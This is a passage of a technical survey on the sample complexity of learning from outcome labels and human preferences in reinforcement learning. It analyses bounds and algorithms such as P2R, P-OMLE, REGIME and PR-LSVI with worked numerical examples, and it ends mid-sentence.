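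Under these assumptions, Ren and Xie prove that order H⁴C_sa/ε² trajectories are enough, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that some problems require order H⁴/ε² trajectories, even with deterministic transitions, one state per step, two actions and C_sa of at most 2. For per-step rewards, they cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² from Xie and colleagues (2021), and they conclude that learning from one label per trajectory requires more trajectories by a factor of H. With H = 20 and ε = 1 (a twentieth of the highest possible total), H³/ε² is 8,000 and H⁴/ε² is 160,000.

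### Where the fourth power comes from

A small calculation reproduces the H⁴. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the better action earns 0.55 and the other earns 0.45. Each trajectory gets one label, either a pass worth 20 or a fail worth 0, and the probability of a pass is the trajectory's total reward divided by 20. The label averages to the total reward, but its standard deviation is about 10.

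Given 40,000 trajectories with coin-flip actions, the learner can compare the average label after each of the two actions at a step. The true difference and its standard error are both 0.1, so the learner picks the wrong action at about 16 per cent of the steps and loses about 0.32 in total. If H doubles, the noise can obscure differences twice as large at twice as many steps. The total loss therefore grows as H²/√n, and keeping it below ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories.

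Less noise in the labels would lower this figure. If the label were the sum of 20 step scores, each with independent noise, its standard deviation would be about 2.2 instead of 10, and the number of trajectories needed would grow as H³/ε². If the label were the exact total, a few dozen trajectories would typically be enough to solve for all 20 differences. If the learner sees a noisy score for every step, the same task needs only order H²/ε² trajectories. Here, one noisy label per trajectory can therefore increase the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H² compared with one per step. Ren and Xie's single factor of H comes from comparing the hardest problems for each kind of label, which are not the same problems.

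The claim that the upper and lower bounds match also depends on ignoring log|R|, which Ren and Xie's notation hides in the upper bound. For a deterministic task like this one, with actions in the data chosen by coin flip, combining least squares with the bound of Yuan and colleagues gives a sample requirement of order H³ log|R|/ε². A family of such tasks can therefore require H⁴/ε² samples only if log|R| grows at least in proportion to H, as it does when the better action at each step is unknown and there are 2^H possibilities. With log|R| written out, the two bounds may still differ by a factor of about H.

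### Comparisons in place of scores

To handle preferences, Ren and Xie draw both trajectories from the same policy and fit the reward by logistic loss instead of squared error. The rest of OPAC stays the same. The judge prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(γ × the difference in total reward), where γ measures how decisive the judge is. The shortfall is at most of order

√(1 + 1/α_C) × [H²√(C_sa/n) + √(c_C H C_sa/n)],

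so it has the same leading dependence on H and C_sa as before, multiplied by a factor that depends on α_C. Ren and Xie treat α_C and c_C as constants of the preference model that describe how well comparisons identify rewards over the range from 0 to H. But that range grows with H, and the constants must change with it.

In the earlier example of a safe route and a gamble, the rewards can be spread over H steps. If a coin flip determines the route for each trajectory in the data, C_sa is at most 2, but the number of comparisons any learner needs still grows roughly as e^(γH/2). Since the other factors in the bound are powers of H, at least one of the two constants must contain this exponential.

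If the judge responds to the average reward per step, then γ = 1/H and κ no longer grows exponentially with H. It still grows in proportion to H, because such a judge is less decisive about any given difference in total reward. For 20 steps, κ is about 102 instead of 485 million. Preferences therefore preserve the H⁴ rate for a fixed horizon and a fixed judge, but that rate does not describe how the requirement grows as tasks get longer.

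The corresponding theorem of Jia and colleagues contains the exponential explicitly. They join each pair of trajectories into one process with 2H steps, count rewards in the second half negatively, and apply their lemma to it. When total rewards lie between 0 and V, the number of comparisons is proportional to H³C_sa V²e^(4V)/ε². The factor V²e^(4V) is 55 for V = 1 and about 12 billion for V = 5, whereas the κ² in FREEHAND's bound is about 22,600 for V = 5. Jia and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range fundamental to the Bradley-Terry model. The gamble is evidence for this when transitions are random, but SE-POPO avoids the exponential in a bandit by choosing its own comparisons.

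### When every step has to succeed

All the C_sa bounds so far assume that the total reward is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider a task in which each step either succeeds or fails and the outcome is 1 only if every step succeeds, like a lock with H binary digits. With coin-flip data, C_sa is still 2, but only one trajectory in 2^H opens the lock and the others have the label 0.

They prove that any learner with n such trajectories has an expected shortfall of at least (1 − n × 2^(1−H))/4 on some lock. Reducing the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 275 billion for 40. If the learner could see whether each step succeeded, one trajectory would reveal the whole combination. Comparisons are no better than scores here, because a judge who cares only about the outcome has no preference between two failures.

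For outcomes that combine step rewards in other ways, Ren and Xie give a polynomial bound with two further coefficients. The first measures how much two sets of step rewards can differ while producing similar outcomes, and is about 10 million for the 20-digit lock. The second measures how much information about rewards is lost in a step of dynamic programming. The theorem does not cover every case where the outcome is the ordinary sum of step rewards. If the class allows a constant to move from one step's rewards to another's, the first coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, although OPAC's original theorem still applies.

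Ren and Xie cite 2023 work by Lightman and colleagues, who found that when language models are trained to solve mathematics problems, feedback on each step of a solution can outperform feedback on the final result. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such gap probably comes from the algorithms and not from a statistical advantage of step labels. But their theorem compares step rewards with the sum of those rewards. A proof is correct only if all its steps are, so labels for the correctness of each step resemble the digits of the lock, as Ren and Xie also observe. Such labels could have a large statistical advantage.

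In practice, the gap in sample complexity between outcome labels and step labels depends on how often the data contain a success. If the policy that generated the data gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of its 20-step solutions are correct, and outcome labels are informative. At 200 steps, fewer than one solution in 28,000 is correct, so almost all the outcome labels are the same.

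### Learning online from outcomes

An online learner can choose policies that reach useful states, so its sample complexity depends on coverability rather than on the coverage of a fixed dataset. Coverability is the smallest concentrability that any single data distribution could achieve against all policies in the class. With S states and A actions at each step, it is at most SA. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an optimistic algorithm that uses one label per episode, and the number of episodes it needs is of order H³/ε² times the coverability.

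The same work proves that outcome labels are exponentially worse than step labels for some decision processes. This gap can arise even with two steps and deterministic transitions, when changes in the two rewards cancel. Suppose the first action is a direction in 100-dimensional space, and x is the cosine of its angle to an unknown best direction. The first step gives a reward of (1 + x)/2. The second gives (1 − x)/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1/4 otherwise. The total reward is exactly 1 unless the chosen direction is within 60 degrees of the best one, in which case it is higher, up to 1.25.

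A learner that sees the first reward can find the best direction from 100 well-chosen actions, because that reward is a linear function of 100 unknown numbers. A learner that sees only the total gets the label 1 almost every time, because fewer than one direction in 250,000 lies within 60 degrees of the best. Each failed attempt rules out only that fraction of the possibilities. In 200 dimensions the fraction is below one in 70 billion. This is consistent with the upper bound, because coverability here is at least as large as the number of actions. A learner that sees the step rewards can do much better than coverability suggests because those rewards have a simple structure that their sum lacks.

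When transitions are deterministic, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* removes the assumption of Bellman completeness. The learner then has no transition noise to subtract, so it can fit a value function directly. Yuan and colleagues use the same fact in an offline analysis for language models. For each trajectory, they sum the gaps between each step's value and that step's reward plus the next step's value, then minimise the square of the sum. Only the total of the step rewards matters, so one outcome label per trajectory is enough. For the KL-regularised objective, with exact optimisation, their bound is of order H³/ε² times the dimension of the model class and a coverage coefficient for all policies in the class.

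A seven-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 30.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 28.9 per cent for GRPO with the same number of sampled answers per problem. Both methods learn from outcomes, so the experiment does not measure what step labels would add.

A learner that can restart the environment from intermediate states can also make its own step labels. It takes an action, follows some fixed policy to the end, and records the outcome. Averaging these outcomes estimates the policy's Q-function, the expected reward after each state and action. Jia and colleagues prove that using the Q-function as a step reward can lead to the wrong policy. In their example, the first action leads to one of two rooms and earns nothing. The actions in the first room earn 1 and 0, and those in the second earn 2/3 and 1/2. The fixed policy always takes the worse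 action, so its Q-values for entering the rooms are 0 and 1/2. Adding the best Q-value inside each room to the Q-value for entering it gives totals of 1 for the first room and 7/6 for the second. The learner therefore enters the second room and earns 2/3, which is 1/3 less than it could have earned in the first.

The policy's advantage function avoids this error by subtracting each state's value before summing. In the example, the sums become 1 and 2/3, which are the true best totals for the two rooms. In general, a policy's total advantage equals its value minus the value of the fixed policy, so a policy that maximises total advantage also maximises value. But the step labels still have to come from outcomes. Labelling every step of a 20-step trajectory takes at least 20 further runs, each with its own outcome label, and more if the outcomes are noisy.

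## Can ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms run on preferences?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a numerical reward after each step or episode. Wang and colleagues show that a learner can use such an algorithm unchanged by putting a small program between it and the judge. The program returns a number whenever the algorithm requests a reward, and queries the judge only when earlier comparisons do not determine that number closely enough.

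Two simpler designs have drawbacks. The learner could ask the judge about every sample, but the human work would grow with the number of episodes, and training would have to pause at every iteration to wait for answers. It could also fit a reward function first and run reinforcement learning afterwards, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But without a good initial dataset, the learner would first have to explore the environment to find behaviour worth comparing, which is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

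### The preference-to-reward interface

The program, which Wang and colleagues call P2R, runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory τ_0 as the baseline for all later comparisons. It also keeps a set B of candidate rewards, which starts as the whole class R. When the algorithm queries the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R takes four steps.

1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
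2. Otherwise, it computes the lead r(τ) − r(τ_0) for every candidate r in B. If all these leads lie within 2ε_0 of each other, it returns any one of them without asking the judge.
3. If they do not, the judge compares τ with τ_0 m times. P2R returns the reward difference that would produce the observed share of wins. With a logistic link function, 60 per cent wins gives a label of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.
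4. It then removes from B every candidate whose squared errors on the labels from step 3 add up to more than ε_0²/4.

Every label is too low by the constant r(τ_0), which does not affect the choice of policy.

Suppose a robot earns an unknown number of points per letter delivered and another unknown number per parcel, and delivered nothing in the baseline run. The first run with one letter and the first with one parcel both require comparisons. A run with one of each can then be labeled without further comparisons, because the remaining candidates' values for it differ by at most 1.4ε_0. A run with five letters requires comparisons again, because any error in the value of a letter is multiplied by five and the candidates' values can differ by up to 5ε_0.

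### How much error can the algorithm tolerate?

Labels from P2R can be wrong by up to 2ε_0. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust with sample complexity C if it finds an ε-optimal policy in C episodes even when every label is wrong by up to g(ε). P2R therefore sets ε_0 = g(ε)/2.

When there are finitely many states and actions, any algorithm can tolerate errors of up to ε/(4H) in the reward of each step. Over H steps, such errors change a policy's value by at most ε/4. If the algorithm finds a policy within ε/2 of the best under the inaccurate rewards, that policy is within ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε of the best under the true rewards. Aiming for ε/2 instead of ε takes about four times as many episodes, a constant factor that O notation omits.

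### How often does the interface need the judge?

Whenever P2R consults the judge, two candidates in B disagree about τ by at least 2ε_0, so at least one of them is wrong by ε_0 or more. But that candidate has fitted all the earlier labels. The eluder dimension limits how many times this can happen. For a class of functions and a scale ε, it is the length of the longest sequence x_1, x_2, … in which every x_i comes with two functions f and f′ from the class such that

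√(Σ_(j<i) (f(x_j) − f′(x_j))²) ≤ ε′ and |f(x_i) − f′(x_i)| ≥ ε′

for some ε′ of at least ε. In other words, f and f′ nearly agree on everything before x_i and then disagree on x_i.

For a table of n unrelated rewards, the eluder dimension is about n. For linear rewards with d coefficients, it is about d times a logarithm, where the logarithm allows for cases like the five letters. The eluder dimension can be much larger than the complexity measures of supervised learning. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives an example where the eluder dimension is n but the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which determines how much data a supervised learner needs, is 1. One such class describes n boxes, at most one of which contains a prize. A learner that must find the prize may need to open nearly all of them, while one that only predicts the contents of randomly drawn boxes can guess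 "empty" until it sees the prize.

This is a problem for neural network rewards. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The same text notes that a different algorithm can do better on this class, so a large eluder dimension does not prove that learning is hard.

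Using a baseline can also increase the eluder dimension. Suppose there are 50 candidate rewards, and candidate i gives every trajectory 0.1 × i points plus a bonus of 0.1 for trajectory i. The learner can identify the candidate from two exact numerical rewards. Subtracting the reward of a baseline that never gets the bonus leaves only the bonus, and the learner may have to try 49 trajectories to find it. For a general class with eluder dimension D, Wang and colleagues bound the dimension after this subtraction by order HD^1.5/ε. The comparison bound below contains the square of this dimension, so the bound could grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

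### The theorem

Let d be the eluder dimension after subtracting the baseline. P2R consults the judge about at most d trajectories. Because step 4 adds up the squared errors of as many as d labels, each label has to be accurate to about ε_0/√d, or P2R might discard the true reward. Estimating one reward difference this accurately takes about κ²d/ε_0² comparisons. Multiplying by d trajectories gives

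d²κ²/g(ε)²

comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. The number of episodes is C, the same as with visible rewards. The theorem assumes realizability and a known link function whose slope has a positive lower bound, without which the best policy may be impossible to identify.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues analyze UCBVI-BF, an optimistic algorithm for processes with finitely many states, when the judge compares single steps, each worth between 0 and 1. Their bounds are of order H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons. With H = 10 steps, S = 20 states, A = 5 actions, ε = 1 (a tenth of the highest possible total) and κ about 5.1, these expressions equal 100,000 episodes and about 26 million comparisons.

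These episodes contain a million steps but only 100 different pairs of state and action, so P2R asks the judge at most 100 questions. It needs about 260,000 answers to each one, and the constants in the proof would multiply that number by more than 4,000.

Wang and colleagues conclude that RLHF may be no more difficult than standard reinforcement learning. In this example, that is true of the number of episodes, but the judge has to make 260 comparisons per episode. This ratio depends on how complicated the reward is. If the reward were linear in three known features, d would be about 4 (three coefficients and the constant), and the bound would fall to about 41,000 comparisons, fewer than the number of episodes.

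The factor S²A² is also larger than necessary for a table. The learner could drop the set B and compare each of the 100 pairs with the baseline the first time it encounters that pair. Each label would then need an accuracy of g(ε) instead of g(ε)/√d, because the learner would no longer add up squared errors. This would take on the order of H²SAκ²/ε² comparisons, or 260,000 in total, which is still more than the number of episodes.

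Comparing single steps keeps κ small, but the judge has to consider only the immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and leads to a step that earns 0.6. A judge who looks ahead would label these actions 1 and 0.6. Adding the labels for both steps would then count the 0.6 twice, giving 1 for the first route and 1.2 for the second, and the learner would choose the worse route.

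### What the choice of algorithm does to the human cost

P2R works with other algorithms, but the number of comparisons depends on how much error they tolerate. In the table below, F is a class of value functions, and d_BE (the Bellman-eluder dimension) measures how many times their one-step errors can be large when earlier data suggested they were small. P is a class of transition models with complexity d_P. The bounds omit constants and logarithms of other quantities, and the OMLE row assumes the algorithm needs no additional exploratory policies.

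| Algorithm | Tolerated error g(ε) | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF, for a table | ε/H | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²κ²/ε² |
| GOLF, for value functions | ε/(H√d_BE) | d_BE H⁴ log\|F\|/ε² | d_BE d²H²κ²/ε² |
| OMLE, for transition models and trajectory labels | ε/√d | H²d_P log\|P\|/ε² + Hd/ε | d³κ²/ε² |
| Any algorithm, after a conversion | 1/C | C | d²κ²C² |

The conversion in the last row replaces each reward with a random label of 2H or −2H whose average is the reward. A small error in the reward barely changes the probabilities of the two labels, so an error of at most 1/C raises the probability of failure over C episodes by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. But the number of comparisons now grows with the square of the number of episodes. With C = 100,000, d = 100 and κ = 5.1, it is about 2.6 × 10¹⁵. The claim that P2R's number of human comparisons does not grow with the sample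 complexity therefore holds only for algorithms with a better g(ε).

If the judge compares whole trajectories, P2R can supply only one label per trajectory. UCBVI-BF and GOLF normally use a reward at every step, so the learner needs an algorithm that can work with the total reward of each trajectory, such as OMLE.

### Changing the algorithm itself

Wang and colleagues attribute the d³ in the OMLE row to treating the algorithm as a black box. They also give a version, P-OMLE, that uses the comparisons directly. P-OMLE keeps every pair of reward function and transition model that fits the data well.

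1. It chooses the policy, reward and transition model with the largest predicted lead over τ_0.
2. It runs that policy, and the judge compares the run with τ_0 once.
3. It runs exploratory episodes to learn the transitions, then drops rewards and transition models whose likelihood is too low.

A single noisy answer is enough in each round because it goes straight into the likelihood, so P-OMLE doesn't have to estimate any one reward precisely. Its bound on comparisons is of order

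H²κ²d log|R|/ε² + H²d_P log|P|/ε²,

again without additional exploratory policies. The dependence on d falls from cubic to linear. If the reward is linear in its features, however, the logarithm of the class size also grows in proportion to d, so the improvement is really from d³ to d². The new bound also has a factor of H² that the OMLE row lacks. With d = 100, H = 10 and a million candidate rewards, the reward term is about seven times smaller than P2R's bound. With enough candidates to make log|R| equal to 100, the two are equal.

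The second term appears because P-OMLE queries the judge in every round, even when only the transitions are uncertain. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) restates this term as H²S²A/ε² for the tabular case. With the worked example's numbers, that allows 200,000 comparisons even if R contains only one reward function. P2R would need none, because there would be no disagreement between candidate reward functions to resolve.

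*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* still uses an ordinary algorithm as a black box, but runs it in every round. Each round, the method draws a random reward that is plausible given the data, runs the algorithm to find a good policy for that reward, and has the judge compare a run of this policy with a run of the previous round's policy. For linear rewards, it needs order κd³/ε² comparisons, while the same paper gives κ²d³/ε² for P2R. But a thousand rounds with an algorithm that takes 100,000 episodes per run would use 100 million episodes. The paper acknowledges this drawback and suggests that the learner might explore once in a way that works for every possible reward.

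P2R and P-OMLE both compare every run with the same early trajectory, so they share the weakness that Chen and colleagues found in fixed reference policies. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local slope of the link function could replace the worst-case slope in κ. This substitution may not help much if the early trajectory is poor, because the reward differences the learner has to measure are then large.

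### Ranking several trajectories at once

The judge could also rank K trajectories in one query. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. The judge ranks a trajectory first with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then chooses the next from those that remain in the same way, until all are ranked. In this model, the outcomes of two pairwise comparisons within one ranking are independent if they share no trajectory.

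Wang and colleagues use this property to collect repeated comparisons with fewer queries. Ranking a list with five copies of τ and five copies of τ_0 gives five independent comparisons of the two trajectories. The 26 million comparisons in the worked example would then take about 5.2 million rankings. In general, the number of queries falls by a factor of order K, until one ranking gives all m comparisons.

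They doubt that this gain is real, because a person is unlikely to rank copies of the same two items independently. Someone who recognises the copies would put all five copies of the better item first, which gives one answer instead of five. The same doubt applies to P2R without rankings, since it assumes 260,000 independent answers to one question. Asking different people would make the answers more independent, but their disagreements might reflect different tastes, whereas the model assumes a single reward function.

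Results for bandits suggest that the benefit of comparing more than two options at once depends on what the judge reports. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, a 2018 paper, proves that if the judge names only the winner among k options, the best achievable sample complexity is of the same order as for pairs. A larger query covers more options, but each one wins less often. Having the judge rank the top few options does reduce the number of queries.

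For multi-step problems, *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) points out that several earlier guarantees for rankings, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, do not improve with longer rankings and can get worse. The paper proves that longer rankings can help under the Plackett-Luce model. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), this requires choosing sufficiently informative sets to rank, and splitting the rankings into pairs can still work better in practice.

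### When both runs have to be good

P2R guarantees a good final policy, but a company that shows users two answers and asks which is better may want both to be good. Kausik and colleagues measure how good both are by averaging the shortfalls of the two runs. Suppose one run always comes from the parcel-fetching robot's coin-flip policy, which has value 0.475, while the best policy has value 0.8. The average shortfall is then at least 0.16 per round, even if the other run always comes from the best policy.

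Kausik and colleagues prove that an ordinary algorithm always fails if it treats the two runs as a single process whose reward is the first run's reward minus the second's. It fails because it maximises the difference by pairing a good policy with a bad one. For the robot, it would pair turning right and asking (0.8) with turning right and searching (0). The average shortfall would be 0.4 per round, or 400 after a thousand rounds.

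The solution needs access to the algorithm's confidence set, the models that remain plausible given the data. The learner keeps only the policies that are optimal under at least one of these models, then runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. As the set shrinks, both policies approach the best one.

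## How should a learner explore, and which comparisons should it ask for?

A learner that sees rewards can explore optimistically by running the policy that does best under the most favourable plausible model, then using the reward it receives to confirm or correct its estimate. When the learner sees only comparisons, a single run gives it no information about reward, so it has to choose two policies, and the judge's answer gives information only about the difference between them.

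Suppose the parcel-fetching robot's building gets a lift, and the robot doesn't know how much using it is worth. It can take the lift and ask for the parcel, take the lift and search, or take the stairs and ask. Comparing the two lift policies gives information about asking and searching but none about the lift, because both policies use it. So the learner can know the difference in value between two policies exactly while each policy's own value remains very uncertain. To learn about the lift, the robot has to compare a lift policy with the stairs policy.

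For a linear reward, let φ(π) be the average feature vector of a run of π. Let Σ be the sum of zzᵀ over the comparisons so far, where z is the feature difference between the two runs. The uncertainty about how much better π is than π′ is then proportional to

u(π, π′) = √((φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′))).

A learner judged only on its final policy can choose the pair of policies with the largest u. If every run counts towards regret, both policies also have to be good.

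### The first algorithms

Novoseller and colleagues' dueling posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over transition models and reward functions, given the data so far, instead of computing u. In each round it draws two models independently, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and updates the distribution using the judge's answer. If the distribution gives the lift a 50 per cent chance of being the better route, the two policies take different routes half the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, they differ 18 per cent of the time, so the robot rarely takes the route that is probably worse, but most of its comparisons are between two runs of the same policy. Each round requires only ordinary planning, but the guarantee is asymptotic.

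Xu and colleagues obtained finite-time bounds by working backwards from the last step. In each state, a dueling bandit algorithm finds the best action by comparing runs that start with different actions and then follow the policy already found for later steps. The parcel robot would first learn to ask at the front desk, and then compare turning left with turning right. To reach a given state, the learner gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and runs ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs no human comparisons. Errors can add up over H steps, so each choice has to be accurate to about ε/H, which is why their bound of H²SA/ε² comparisons includes the factor H². The method treats every state separately and needs their assumption that better policies win more often.

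### Optimism over pairs of policies

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) consider finitely many states, unknown transitions and a reward that is linear in d features of the trajectory. Their learner keeps every policy that could still be the best one and runs the two whose difference is most uncertain. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bound as

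(S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²

pairs of trajectories, leaving out H, logarithms and the sizes of the feature and coefficient vectors. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the reward. The judge labels every pair, including those the learner needs only to find out how the environment behaves.

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) reports that there is no known way to run this algorithm efficiently, even for processes with finitely many states. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5²⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, or about 10¹⁴⁰. Ordinary planning avoids listing them because the expected reward is a sum over steps, so the planner can choose the best last action and work backwards. The uncertainty u is not such a sum, so backward planning does not work for it. Solving two ordinary planning problems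 would find the policies that differ most along any one direction in feature space, but the learner would have to search over all directions.

### Collecting trajectories before asking for comparisons

Zhan and colleagues use the same measure of uncertainty in their algorithm, REGIME, but finish all exploration before asking the judge anything.

1. The learner explores without rewards until it has a transition model that is accurate, on average, for the states any policy visits.
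2. Inside this model, it finds the two policies with the largest u. It adds their average feature difference to Σ as if it had compared them, then repeats this until it has N pairs.
3. It runs each pair of policies once in the real environment.
4. The judge compares the N pairs of trajectories.
5. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and outputs the policy with the highest estimated value.

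Step 2 is a form of experimental design. It needs no answers from the judge because u depends on which features have been compared, not on which option won. In the earlier example, only one comparison in 100 varied politeness, which multiplied the possible error for that feature by 10. If accuracy pairs and politeness pairs were the only kinds available, REGIME would alternate between them, and the multiplier would be about 1.4 for both features.

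The proof depends on how quickly the largest u falls. Each new pair makes Σ larger, so the largest remaining uncertainty never rises. A standard lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties over all N rounds by about Hd, up to a logarithm, where Hd is the number of unknown coefficients when each step has its own d. The last one is no larger than the average, so after N rounds every pair of policies has u² of at most about Hd/N. Maximum likelihood has an error of about κ√(Hd) in the matching norm. Multiplying the two gives an error of κHd/√N in the estimated difference between any two policies, and setting this equal to ε gives

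N = κ²H²d²/ε².

The published theorem has H⁵ in place of H² when the feature and coefficient vectors at each step have length at most 1. (The paper's formula for κ contains e^(2r_max), where r_max is the largest total reward, but its definition of κ gives e^(r_max).)

The number of comparisons does not depend on the transitions because the learner uses the judge's answers only to fit the reward and learns the transition model from unlabelled episodes. If we leave out H again, REGIME needs κ²d²/ε² comparisons and about as many trajectories as the earlier algorithm. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, d = 10, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, both need about 10 billion pairs of trajectories. The earlier algorithm requires a comparison for every pair, whereas REGIME requires about 260,000 comparisons.

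This saving requires a reward that is much simpler than the environment. If the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, then d = SA. With 20 states and 5 actions, the total falls only from 46 million comparisons to 26 million. A large κ also reduces the saving, because the reward term then dominates both bounds.

The unlabelled exploration can require a very large amount of data. For 10 steps and 10 features, with vectors of length at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires the average error in the transition probabilities to be a few parts in a million. REGIME may also run very bad policies while exploring, so it has no useful regret bound. But many judges can label the pairs in parallel, and a developer can reuse the trajectories to learn another reward that is linear in the same features. Finding the most uncertain pair is still as hard as before.

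### Many states, and comparisons of actions

In a linear process, both the transition probabilities and the rewards are linear in d known features. A full transition model would still have to describe every state, but REGIME uses the model only to compute φ(π), so a second version estimates φ(π) directly. It treats each entry of the feature vector at each step as an artificial reward and estimates its expected value under π from exploratory runs. This takes on the order of H⁹d⁵/ε² trajectories, multiplied by the logarithm of the effective number of policies. The number of states does not appear in this bound. The number of comparisons needed is the same as before.

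A third version has the judge compare actions according to Q⋆, which removes the exponential dependence on the largest total reward. For each step h, the learner chooses two policies, runs the first until step h, and asks which policy's action is better in the state it reaches. This takes κ²H²d²/ε² comparisons per step, or κ²H³d²/ε² over the whole episode. Here κ depends on the largest advantage and can be far smaller, as in the offline version.

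Unlike the offline method, REGIME needs no margin condition, because the data it collects cover every feature direction that matters and so make the greedy policy safe. The judge still has to know how the best policy would continue after either action.

### Large differences can be uninformative

REGIME adds zzᵀ to Σ for each pair with feature difference z, so doubling z counts as four times the information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's answers reveal little about the size of large reward differences, so this weighting can overstate the information from such pairs. It would be correct if the answers were equally informative about reward differences of every size.

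Liu and colleagues criticise earlier designs, including REGIME, for ignoring the slope of the link function, σ′. Liu and colleagues instead multiply zzᵀ, where z is the difference in features between the two options, by σ′ at the estimated reward difference. With one feature and a true coefficient of 1, the information in an answer is z²σ′(z).

| Feature difference z | Weight in REGIME, z² | Information in an answer, z²σ′(z) |
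|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0045 |

A pair that differs by 10 gets 17 times the weight of a pair that differs by 2.4, but it contains about a hundredth of the information.

The same calculation applies to choosing a judge. Liu and colleagues give each judge a rationality parameter that multiplies all reward differences, and they prove that the most rational judge is not always the best one to ask. For example, when the rewards of two responses differ by 1, a judge with parameter 2.4 is about a hundred times as informative as one with parameter 10.

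In a contextual bandit, a learner can select T comparisons from a fixed pool by repeatedly choosing the conversation and judge that most increase the determinant of the information matrix. This shrinks the volume of the confidence region for the reward coefficients. The information a comparison adds depends on the slope of the preference curve, which depends on the unknown reward, so the learner has to update its estimate as answers arrive. It therefore can't send all the questions out at once, as REGIME can, although choosing them in batches recovers some of that advantage. As T grows, the design approaches the one with the smallest possible confidence region. A pessimistic policy based on these data has a shortfall of order √(d/T), up to logarithms and a coverage factor. Choosing comparisons well reduces the coverage factor, but the number needed to reach a shortfall of ε still grows as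 1/ε².

### Exploring with random noise

Wu and Sun's algorithm for linear Markov decision processes, PR-LSVI, adds random noise to the estimated reward so that it doesn't have to search over pairs of policies. It also keeps regret low.

An ordinary optimistic algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty at each step, which works poorly when the judge compares whole trajectories. Suppose a feature's coefficient is uncertain by 3, and the feature has value 1 at the first step and −1 at the second. The trajectory's total reward does not depend on the coefficient, but the two bonuses add up to 6. If the learner instead adds a random error e to the coefficient, the steps receive e and −e, which cancel. The noisy reward is also defined at every step, so ordinary dynamic programming can find the best policy for it.

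In each round, PR-LSVI does the following.

1. It fits the reward to all comparisons so far and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that past comparisons cover poorly.
2. It estimates the value of future states by least squares, adds noise there too, and computes the best policy.
3. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
4. It draws two plausible rewards many times and measures how much they disagree about the difference between the two runs. It asks the judge only if the average disagreement is above a threshold.

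Comparing a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous policy keeps regret low for both. The second trajectory uses the same sequence of policies as the first, one round later, so its total regret is the same apart from the first and last rounds. Wu and Sun contrast this with drawing both trajectories from the latest policy, which tends to make them nearly identical as the policy becomes more deterministic.

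The threshold in step 4 controls the trade-off between regret and the number of comparisons. If it is T^(−a) after T rounds, with a between 0 and 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−a) and the number of comparisons as T^(2a). Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, a learner with a = 1/2 has a regret of 1,000 but asks the judge for a comparison in every round. With a = 1/4, the regret is about 32,000, but the learner asks for only 1,000 comparisons. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can achieve a trade-off with better dependence on T, even for contextual dueling bandits.

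The trade-off is another form of the 1/ε² rate. With a = 1/4, the average regret per round is 0.032, and 1/0.032² is about 1,000. So the number of answers the judge must give depends on the accuracy the learner aims for, and further rounds at that accuracy need few new answers.

With the Bradley-Terry model and finitely many actions, the running time is polynomial in d, H and A. Wu and Sun describe PR-LSVI as the first preference-based algorithm with both sublinear worst-case regret and efficient computation, even when there are only finitely many states. But its regret bound includes a term of order d^8.5 H^5.5 (κ + B²)^1.5 that does not depend on T, where B bounds the length of the coefficient vector. For d = H = 10, this term is at least 8 × 10¹⁴. If each run can lose at most 10, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret for about the first 40 trillion rounds.

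For nonlinear rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun give a version that samples complete models from a posterior distribution, as dueling posterior sampling does. It has a similar trade-off, but its regret is an average over the prior, and the learner must be able to compute the posterior.

### Smooth rewards and transitions

The number of features in a linear process may have to grow with the number of states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) instead assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are smooth functions of the state and action, as measured by a kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are). Its algorithm, PROSTO, also explores with random noise. Each round, it runs two policies and asks for one comparison. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds K.

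For the common Matérn family of kernels, the regret depends on b = 2ν/m + 1, where ν measures smoothness and m is the number of dimensions of the state and action together. The bound grows as

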